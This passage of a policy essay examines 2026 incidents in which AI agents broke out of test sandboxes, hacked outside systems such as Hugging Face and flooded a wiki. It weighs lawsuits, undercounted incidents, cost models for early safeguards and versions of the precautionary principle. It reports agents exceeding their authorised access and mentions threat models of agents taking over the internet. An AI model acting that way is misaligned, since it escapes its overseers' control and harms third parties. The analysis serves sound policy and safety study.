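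No incident shows an AI system that people could not bring back under control, so the February judgement still holds in that respect. But it is a poor guide to what systems can do now. By late August, OpenAI itself was writing that the capabilities of current models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents".

### Whether the tests were too unusual to matter

There are good reasons not to generalise from these incidents. Most of the agents that broke into outside systems had been given hacking tasks. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* pointed out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's break-ins would have happened without prompting, and the article also raised the possibility that such disclosures were partly marketing. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its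 targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Employers rarely assign impossible tasks and allow workers to keep trying for days.

The developers had also turned off many of their own protections. When OpenAI re-ran the exercises with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure fell, in some comparisons by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

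Ordinary computer security may explain much of the rest. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, treats the Hugging Face break-in as more about containment than about the attacker, and he thinks the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic likewise believes that its incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. If that is right, the remedy is better test environments, and the modest damage so far gives no reason to think that people are losing control of AI.

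The developers expected to be in control in these settings. They had chosen the tasks, they or their contractors ran the computers, and they kept detailed records and could end a run at any time. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and thought it was secure, and Anthropic thought there was no internet connection. A company that believes this has no particular reason to look for break-ins, which helps explain why they went unnoticed for so long. A hospital or bank that runs agents among its own files may have better filters, but it will seldom know as much about the model or have as many specialists to watch it.

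Unusual conditions also explain some cases better than others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given it internet access. No misconfiguration was to blame in that case. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, but its task was desk research that any customer might request. In October, the agents were doing everyday work at a company that already required an automated reviewer to block attempts to get round its security.

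The sceptics are right that a hacking test with the safeguards off doesn't show how often a customer's agent will break into something. They have a weaker answer to the finding that expert supervisors, on their own premises, were wrong about what their agents could reach and took days or months to discover the mistake.

### Whether OpenAI should have seen it coming

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct,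 and impose civil penalties. No court has ruled on the claims.

If Bonta is right, the attack was at least partly due to negligence, and we can learn less from it about the limits of what careful people can oversee. The sighting in May and the decision on 27 June to let the run continue both support him. By then the supervisors had the information, time and authority to stop the agents, but they did not do so. OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals. The agents got out through software flaws that nobody had known about, so OpenAI could hardly have predicted the route, but after May it had reason to expect that agents would look for one.

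According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also points to the technical and independent reports the company published and to stronger safeguards. This fairly answers the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely careless, but it does little to rebut the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every laboratory has identified.

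### The incidents nobody has counted

Bonta described the attack as only one of 80 known incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and "lost control" has a much milder meaning here than it did for Bengio and colleagues.

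A list like this includes only incidents that somebody found and then chose, or had, to disclose. Anthropic might never have found its break-ins if OpenAI had not announced its own, and even then its first search missed one. A developer that searches thoroughly will therefore look worse than one that never looks. The most important incidents are probably the most likely to be missing, because an agent that hid its actions well would not have been caught. The lack of serious concealment in the known cases is thus only weak evidence that it does not happen.

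Developers also do not always disclose such incidents. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not made the episode public. The company has since adopted a voluntary system for reporting such cases. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events.

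The public record also overrepresents failed supervision, because there is usually no incident to report when a monitor stops an agent in time. Uneventful runs also far outnumber incidents. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in, and these were hacking tests. OpenAI cautions that its published cases do not reflect how often its models are misaligned, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

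After it found the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is the best evidence so far that such break-ins are rare at one company. But Claude did the closer review of the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan selected. At one minute per transcript, a person working nonstop would have needed more than 17 years to review them.

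## Why waiting for harm can cost more than acting early

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did modest damage, and people could still shut them down. A government might reasonably want stronger evidence before it pays for safeguards against a catastrophe. If it waits for a serious accident, it will at least know that the danger exists and roughly what would have prevented it.

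People who want pre-emptive safeguards, or protections put in place before harm occurs, argue that waiting to learn from actual harm may do too much damage. They usually give four reasons: some harm is permanent, safeguards take time to build, warnings can come too late, and a technology becomes harder to change once many people depend on it. These reasons often appear together, but any of them could be wrong while the others are right.

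### Harm that nobody can undo

Learning from mistakes works well only when the mistake leaves people able to try again. A bank whose software charges customers twice can refund them and fix the software, but if an AI agent publishes patients' medical records, nobody can make the people who read them forget.

Wiener considered an extreme case in 1960. He thought learning machines might well end up deciding when to fire nuclear weapons. The checkers programs of his day improved by studying past games, but nobody could train a machine on past nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. Weapons would also change too fast for old wars to be a useful guide. The machine would have to learn from war games instead, and if their scoring did not match what the country really wanted, it might win on points even if the country did not survive.

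The machine's overseers could not learn to supervise it from repeated failures either, so they would have to rely on tests and simulations that might be wrong in ways they had not noticed.

Irreversibility alone does not justify a safeguard, though. People still drive even though road deaths are permanent. A safeguard can also do permanent harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A safeguard that delayed a cure for that long would also lead to deaths. The case for a safeguard therefore depends on the size and likelihood of the permanent losses with and without it.

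### Safeguards that take years to build

A society, like a single overseer, has to act before harm becomes irreversible, but over months and years rather than seconds. Somebody has to notice the danger, work out what would help, and build it in time.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years that the US Congress can take to act. The European Union may be no faster. It passed the AI Act in March 2024, but the rules for high-risk systems will not apply until almost four years later. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would go in two years from completing tasks that take an expert a week to completing tasks that take an expert about two years.

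Such trends can stop at any time. If this one continues, it also creates a problem for people who want to start early, because a safeguard designed for today's agents may be out of date by the time it is ready.

Some safeguards take much longer to put in place than others. An engineer can cap an AI agent's spending in an afternoon. Training a few hundred inspectors takes much longer, and nobody knows how long it will take to solve open research problems about controlling very capable systems. Lead time is a good reason to start early on slow safeguards, but it gives little reason to hurry the quick ones. It is also a stronger reason to prepare a safeguard than to use it. A government can hire inspectors and draft a law now, then decide later whether to bring the law into force.

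### Warnings that come late

A warning is timely if the evidence of danger arrives early enough for people to build safeguards and for those safeguards to work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that if people detect a danger late, they may never get to use a safeguard that would have worked. OpenAI could have shut down its hacking tests at any point in July, but it did not know it needed to until eight days after the break-in began.

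Automatic limits and sealed test environments avoid this problem, but somebody has to build them before the danger appears.

A good safety record can make a danger harder to see. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. They think those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Yet even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a shuttle would have about a 39% chance of surviving its first nine.

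Good test results can mislead people too. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. These models still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones.

The incidents of 2026 give some reason to hope that AI systems will usually fail in minor ways before they fail in major ones, which may give people plenty of warning. Small break-ins came before any large one, the public learned about them, and the companies tightened their safeguards. Early minor failures seem likely from systems that are merely careless, but less likely from one that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage. People also have to act on a warning, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

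A government can gain time by responding to earlier signs of danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends basing safety policy mainly on AI systems' demonstrated capabilities, without waiting for widespread use. This would probably also produce more false alarms, since an attack that works in a laboratory may meet obstacles elsewhere.

### When a technology becomes hard to change

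During the brain-scan tool's first year, the hospital could have switched it off and gone back to its radiologists. Once the hospital has stopped training people to read scans, switching the tool off would mean closing the service.

Collingridge (1980) described the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. One reason is that people and institutions adjust to a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and resist control just when the risks are clear enough to show what kind of control would help.

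Collingridge's dilemma is as much a warning about early regulation as a reason for it, although people often cite it in support. An early regulator has the power to change a technology but doesn't know what to change. Amodei mentions the dilemma in his June essay when explaining why AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks.

Collingridge wanted people to make decisions that they could reverse or correct later, even after the technology was in wide use, rather than rely on better forecasting. The hospital could do this by keeping a few radiologists in practice, so that it could manage without the tool even if it had not predicted how the tool might fail.

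Some forms of AI are easier to change or withdraw after release than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in a day if its customers can cope without it, but once the company has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies.

### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more exact version of Collingridge's advice. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a choice people can still change has extra value when they expect to learn more. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. It can still build the dam next year if it waits, but it cannot get the valley back if it builds now and then discovers that the valley was worth more. So it may do better to wait even if the dam looks slightly better on today's evidence. Economists call this extra value option value, and it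 exists even if the government is not risk-averse.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, the technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it could not then abandon it. The best course in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as time passes without a disaster. A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its greater abilities would make a disaster more damaging.

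They assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how much they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology, which can reverse the advice.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An AI system brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it also does damage worth 3 in each. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn anything along the way, adopting the system would make sense only if the chance of harm were below 33%. In Gans's model, full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful. If people can then withdraw it, trying it is worthwhile up to a 49% chance of harm. If they cannot, adopting it fully at once is best only below 21%. (The 49% follows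 from Gans's payoffs. The formula printed in the draft has a sign error and would give a higher figure.)

People probably learn about AI in both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. It proposes a cap on how much a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The paper proves that, within its model, no other policy has a better worst case, whatever the company knows that the regulator does not. A slower pace also gives people more time to build safeguards.

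Events in 2026 suggest that we can also learn by examining evidence that already exists. Anthropic could have found its January break-in months earlier by searching its records sooner, without waiting longer or deploying more agents.

Option value can also favour delay when the safeguard itself is costly to undo. If a government builds an expensive testing centre for one kind of model and developers move on to another, it won't get the money back. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for companies considering whether to adopt AI. A company can commit at once, wait, or pay a limited amount for a pilot that teaches it something and leaves the larger decision open. By analogy, a government could test a safeguard on two or three developers before imposing it on all of them.

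*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a caution from earlier research that waiting preserves an option only if there will be a real choice to make later. A government that delays an AI safeguard to keep its options open may lose the chance to use it if the safeguard takes three years to build or the industry becomes powerful enough to block it.

### A simple model of acting and waiting

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let C be the cost of a safeguard, p the chance that the danger is real, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, and w the chance of a timely warning if the danger is real.

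A government that acts now pays for the safeguard even if the danger turns out not to be real, and the safeguard may not prevent all of the loss. Waiting lets the government avoid that expense unless a warning comes, but if the danger is real and no warning comes in time, it suffers the whole loss.

- Expected cost of acting now: C + pL(1 − e)
- Expected cost of waiting: pw[C + L(1 − e)] + p(1 − w)L

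Acting now is therefore cheaper when:

C(1 − pw) < peL(1 − w)

The left side is how much more the government that acts early expects to spend on the safeguard. The right side is the extra loss it expects to prevent, all of which comes from cases where the danger is real and the warning fails.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a danger that would cost $1,000 million, and a $3 million safeguard would prevent half the loss.

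| Chance of a timely warning | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $13.0 million | $15.0 million |
| 70% | $13.0 million | $13.0 million |
| 90% | $13.0 million | $11.1 million |

Acting now and waiting break even when the chance of a timely warning is about 70%. Two officials could agree about the danger, the safeguard and its price, and still disagree about whether to act, because one puts that chance at 60% and the other at 80%. As a rule of thumb when p is small, acting now is cheaper if the chance of missing the warning is greater than the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it can be expected to prevent. Here that is $3 million divided by $10 million, or 30%.

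The model also helps show how much each of the four arguments matters. If people could repair half the damage afterwards at little cost, the break-even point would fall from 70% to about 40%, so irreversibility makes a large difference. Long lead times and late detection directly affect the choice because both reduce w.

Collingridge's argument is a much stronger reason to act early when entrenchment would make later control fail than when it would only make it expensive. If the safeguard cost ten times as much later because everyone had come to rely on the technology, the break-even point would rise only to about 74%, since a government that waits would pay the higher cost in fewer than two cases out of a hundred. But if the delay made the safeguard half as effective, acting now would be cheaper even if a warning were certain.

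### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out false alarms. If a government that waits had a 30% chance of getting a warning when there was no danger, it would sometimes buy the safeguard unnecessarily, and the break-even point would rise to about 79%. Frequent false alarms might also make officials slower to respond to a real one.

The model also doesn't account for learning during the delay. If the government could use that time to design a safeguard that prevented 80% of the loss instead of 50%, the break-even point would fall to about 44%. The chance to learn is probably the best argument for waiting, though people who run an early safeguard also learn from its mistakes.

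The cost of a safeguard should include the benefits people lose because of it, such as the years a patient goes without a new medicine. If these lost benefits raised C from $3 million to $8 million, the break-even point would fall to about 20%, and the government should usually wait.

The result depends on p, the chance of danger. If p were below 0.6%, this safeguard would not be worth buying in advance even if no warning ever came. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate p for AI. The model also compares only average costs. A government that particularly wants to avoid ruin might pay more than the average loss justifies, which is one idea behind precautionary principles.

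### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected, but acting too early may entrench measures that do not work.

Laws can become as hard to change as technologies. A company that has hired staff to comply with a rule may come to prefer that rule to any replacement, and officials usually dislike admitting that a rule they defended was useless. Bengio and colleagues add that acting on limited evidence could produce harmful policies.

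Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary rules. When a company writes a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he thinks the least important requirements may well end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its own rules fairly easily, but a legislature would find it much harder to change a law.

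The model above assumes that the early safeguard works about as well as expected. If the safeguard diverts people from the real danger, e could be close to zero or even negative. This is a strong objection to detailed early rules, but a weaker one to measures that would help with many different failures, such as a reliable way to switch agents off.

### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" AI policy only when the risks it addresses meet a high standard of evidence. California governor Gavin Newsom also appealed to the need for empirical evidence that year when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

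Casper and colleagues object that this evidence is biased. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many have received money from the industry. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also spent years asking for more proof in order to delay regulation. The comparison does not show that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is acting in bad faith, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating their opponents as a single group.

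More usefully, they distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register their most capable models or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Without them, a company may prefer not to write down its worries at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's e-mail about a design fault could later help the other side in court.

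They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute. Amodei says California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require more transparency.

In 2025, Bommasani and a partly different group of colleagues set out a fuller position, which is closer to this view than the dispute suggests. They too warned that the tobacco industry had exploited uncertainty, and they did not want governments to do nothing until better evidence arrived. They recommended encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers from legal action. Casper and colleagues had complained that five of the 2024 article's authors did not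 disclose their ties to companies, and the 2025 article listed such ties.

Bommasani's group also suggested agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive could both sign such an agreement, since the sceptic expects never to have to act on it. It would also save time after a warning.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about rules that commit a government to a great deal, such as a power to block a model's release. Casper and colleagues seem right that governments need some rules to get good evidence, but they take the burden of those rules too lightly. They fairly describe the downside of registering models as some unnecessary paperwork. A thorough outside assessment, however, takes scarce experts away from other work, and a badly chosen one could become the sort of requirement that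 Amodei complains about.

Better evidence can also weaken the case for other early safeguards. Suppose that, in the illustration, incident reporting raised the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 80%. The government should then wait before buying the $3 million safeguard. Its expected costs would fall from $13 million to about $12 million, so it could pay almost $1 million for the reporting and still come out ahead. Both supporters of strict rules and people who would rather wait therefore have reason to want incident reporting.

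### Whether 2023 was too early

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Amodei still thinks slowing down would have made little sense at the time. The models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares it to trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

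By September 2026 Amodei had come to favour slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

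The 2023 half of this argument is a reason not to act as early as possible, because safeguards based on studying the wrong systems may not help much. Wen and colleagues' 2024 findings, for example, seem to have depended partly on the older model they used. But some early work remains useful for years. Debate, which Amodei himself helped propose in 2018, proved useful in training a much more capable model eight years later.

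The 2023 letter also partly answered Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with the extra time. It proposed that companies and independent experts agree on shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. Auditors could have started training before anyone built a dangerous model, although Amodei could fairly reply that they would not yet have known what to look for. Amodei's company also had an interest in the answer, since the pause would have stopped it from training anything stronger than GPT-4.

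The 2026 half supports early safeguards. Amodei acknowledges that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he wants to act on it before a more capable group of agents does serious harm. He thinks people should act when they have something informative to study, which may be well before a disaster.

That works only if the evidence arrives early enough to act on, and by his own estimates it may not. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet he hopes for an extra year or two of alignment work, so he now wants to slow AI down as well as study it.

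Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei's estimate of the time needed is far too low. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a six-month pause in 2023 would have provided only a small part of the time needed. On Amodei's estimate, it would have provided between a quarter and a half, but researchers would have had to spend it on models from which they could learn very little.

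## What the precautionary principle does and does not support

The basic idea of the precautionary principle is that people should take measures against a possible harm even when they are not sure it will happen. The principle appeals to many people because it seems to offer guidance even when they don't know how likely the harm is. Governments may be in that position with severe AI risks, and without some idea of the likelihood, they cannot compare the downsides of acting now with those of waiting.

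The precautionary principle shaped German environmental policy in the 1970s and then spread widely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that versions of it appeared in at least 14 international documents. But it has no universally accepted definition, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. Most versions come from environmental policy, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

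### From Rio to Steel

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under this principle, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone affordable steps that would protect the environment. They may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because the threat is minor.

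Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on the innovator. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on the Wingspread Statement, which calls for precautions against threats of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious. It also requires whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. A chemical company would have to do this for its product, a change from the previous system, in which the government had to make the case against it.

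Reversing the burden of proof means that a company must show, to some agreed standard, that its product is safe. Critics sometimes take this to require proof beyond all doubt, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls that a misconception. The standard can still be very high. Under the strictest version that Sunstein lists, governments should prohibit an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". A clear advantage of reversing the burden is that it gives the company a reason to study its product, whereas a company that may sell until somebody else proves harm may prefer not to know.

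In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower precautionary principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes his illustration. Under one option you either receive $100 or are shot, and under the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you would be wise to choose the second option.

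As a general rule, maximin is far too timid. Suppose one option pays 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrowed conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and would apply the rule only when:

1. decision-makers have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are;
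2. they care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. all the outcomes under discussion are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel gives a version that requires people to specify three things each time they apply it: how bad the possible harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution should follow. For example, the resulting rule could be "if there is some scientific evidence that an activity will cause irreversible harm, replace it with an alternative where feasible".

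Steel requires the precaution to be proportional to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two tests, consistency and efficiency. To be consistent, a precaution must not be one that the rule people have just written also recommends against. To be efficient, people should prefer the cheaper precautions among those that pass the first test. Steel also keeps the core of the Rio version as a constraint on the whole procedure, rejecting any way of making decisions that lets scientific uncertainty cause endless delay.

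### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle, which he considers a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands certainty before anyone regulates it. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

Sunstein objects that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. Strict drug testing protects patients from dangerous medicines, but it also keeps other patients from medicines that would have saved them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks people overlook some of these risks because they look at one danger at a time, and because losses bother them more than missed gains do.

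The objection applies to AI because a strong precautionary principle would forbid both training more capable models and halting that training. If training continues, people might lose control of a model. If a government halts it, medicines that the models would have helped to discover could be delayed, and some patients would die waiting. A less careful developer might also take the lead if companies in other countries carried on.

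People might accept a halt that delayed medicines if it avoided a catastrophe. But a halt could also put a less careful developer in the lead, and that developer could cause the catastrophe the halt was meant to prevent. An international agreement would deal with that problem if everyone kept to it, but medicines would still be delayed.

Critics of Sunstein usually reply that he attacks a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal. This fairly describes most environmental agreements. But Sunstein quotes a real example of the strong version, from a 1990s conference on the protection of European seas. It declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient to stop it.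 With AI, the stakes of regulating and of not regulating may also both be very large.

Some defenders of the principle argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so harm from a new technology should count for more than harm from a rule against it. Steel rejects this argument because a government that enacts a rule is also acting. If a halt it ordered kept a medicine from patients, the government could not claim that it had only failed to prevent harm.

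### Narrower principles

Gardiner's conditions avoid the contradiction because, if people would lose little by taking a precaution, its downsides aren't serious enough for the principle to forbid it. Sunstein answers that the principle then risks being trivial, since anyone would spend a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Steel agrees, and adds that many different decision rules lead to the same choice in such easy cases, so these cases give little indication of what to do when people would lose a lot by taking the precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues from the varied safety practices of navigation that no single principle captures what people mean by precaution.

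For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A supporter of Gardiner could answer that some outcomes, most obviously human extinction, are so bad that no gain makes up for the risk of them. That is a serious argument, but a parent whose child needs a medicine that doesn't exist yet would care a lot about the gains.

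The condition that probabilities be unknown also raises problems. Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely in complete ignorance and can often place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%. He is much less confident about AI, and asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10% and 60% for the chance that it does horrific harm within 50 years. But the case for precaution may not require total ignorance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the principle is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. On that view, people could give extra weight to the worst outcomes even if they had decent estimates.

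Steel's consistency test addresses Sunstein's objection more directly. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how he applies the test to climate change. Steel counts climate change as a possible catastrophe because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax might reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he does not consider catastrophic. A rule against possible catastrophes therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it.

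The reviewer complains that Steel never makes clear what a catastrophe is, or how to compare a medical one with an economic one. He also thinks Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because Steel wants caution both from the scientists who assess a danger and from the regulators who respond to it. Similar double counting could happen with AI if evaluators leaned towards alarm when the evidence was unclear and officials, unaware of this, added their own safety margin.

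In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), Sunstein also supports a narrower principle of taking precautions against worst cases when the outcome could be catastrophic. One of his reasons is that politicians tend to put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he recommends a separate principle for irreversible harm, which is to pay for the option of preventing it later.

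In his 2024 essay, Sunstein says maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and the cautious choice does not involve extremely large losses. A regulator can often roughly judge whether these conditions hold without assigning probabilities. But Sunstein warns against applying the rule to every imaginable disaster. A society that spent heavily to eliminate each of 20 possible catastrophes might have nothing left to address a very bad harm that had a 90% chance of happening.

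Although he is the principle's best-known critic, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This position is closer to that of the principle's supporters than his earlier work would suggest.

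### Two proposals, five versions

Two proposals show how much the choice of version of the principle matters. The first would require companies that run AI agents to keep full records of their agents' actions for a year, and to give them to investigators after a serious incident. The second would have one country halt the training of models more capable than today's until developers show that people could control them.

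| Version | Duty to keep records | Halt to training |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Supports it if the cost is reasonable | Leaves it open, because the cost is in dispute |
| Wingspread Statement | Asks for much more | Requires it, unless the halt must also be proved safe |
| Gardiner | Gives no clear answer | Supports it only if people care little about the gains and the halt would work |
| Steel | Supports it | Depends on how long it lasts and who takes part |
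| Sunstein on catastrophes | Supports it | Depends on what people would lose |

Strictly applied, Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle does not support record-keeping, which is surprising because keeping records costs little and is plainly useful. Anthropic found its January break-in only because it still had the transcripts. But Gardiner's rule, maximin, compares only worst outcomes, and the worst outcome is a permanent loss of control whether or not anyone has kept records. The rule therefore ranks keeping records and not keeping them equally. The same is true of most modest safeguards, which make a disaster less likely without making it impossible. This seems to be a weakness in maximin more than in the safeguards.

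The Wingspread Statement fails to support the duty for the opposite reason. Under it, keeping good records does not entitle a company to run agents that it cannot show are safe. The records also carry a small risk, because they may contain patients' names or customers' payment details that a thief could steal. Under the strong version of the principle that Sunstein attacks, even that small risk would count against the duty. Steel's version and Sunstein's own can disregard it when applied to catastrophic risks.

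The versions differ more sharply on a halt. Under the Rio version, a developer cannot reject a halt just because nobody has proved the next model will be dangerous. It can still argue that the drawbacks of a halt would outweigh its benefits, and most of the real disagreement is about whether they would.

Under the Wingspread Statement, the developer would have to show that the next model was safe. It probably couldn't, given that Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal how recklessly its models would behave. This rule clearly favours a halt, but only because it leaves out the people a halt would harm. If the government also had to prove that its halt was safe, the principle would again contradict itself by forbidding both the model and the halt.

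Steel's consistency test gives the most useful answer because it distinguishes between kinds of halt. If severe harm to many millions of people counts as a catastrophe, a halt that delayed cures for common diseases by 20 years might be one too, and the same rule would then recommend against it. A one-year halt that all the leading developers observed would be much easier to defend, since it would delay fewer medicines and would not let a careless rival take the lead. Its supporters would still have to show that no less burdensome measure could meet the same safety target. The test is a problem for people who, like Lifland, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

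Sunstein's catastrophe principle also supports a short halt more than a long one, because a short halt sacrifices less. The principle does not settle whether even a short halt is worthwhile, which depends on whether developers could learn enough from existing models in the meantime and whether waiting for clearer evidence would be reckless. People who accept the principle can disagree about those questions and so vote differently.

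### How often precaution has been a false alarm

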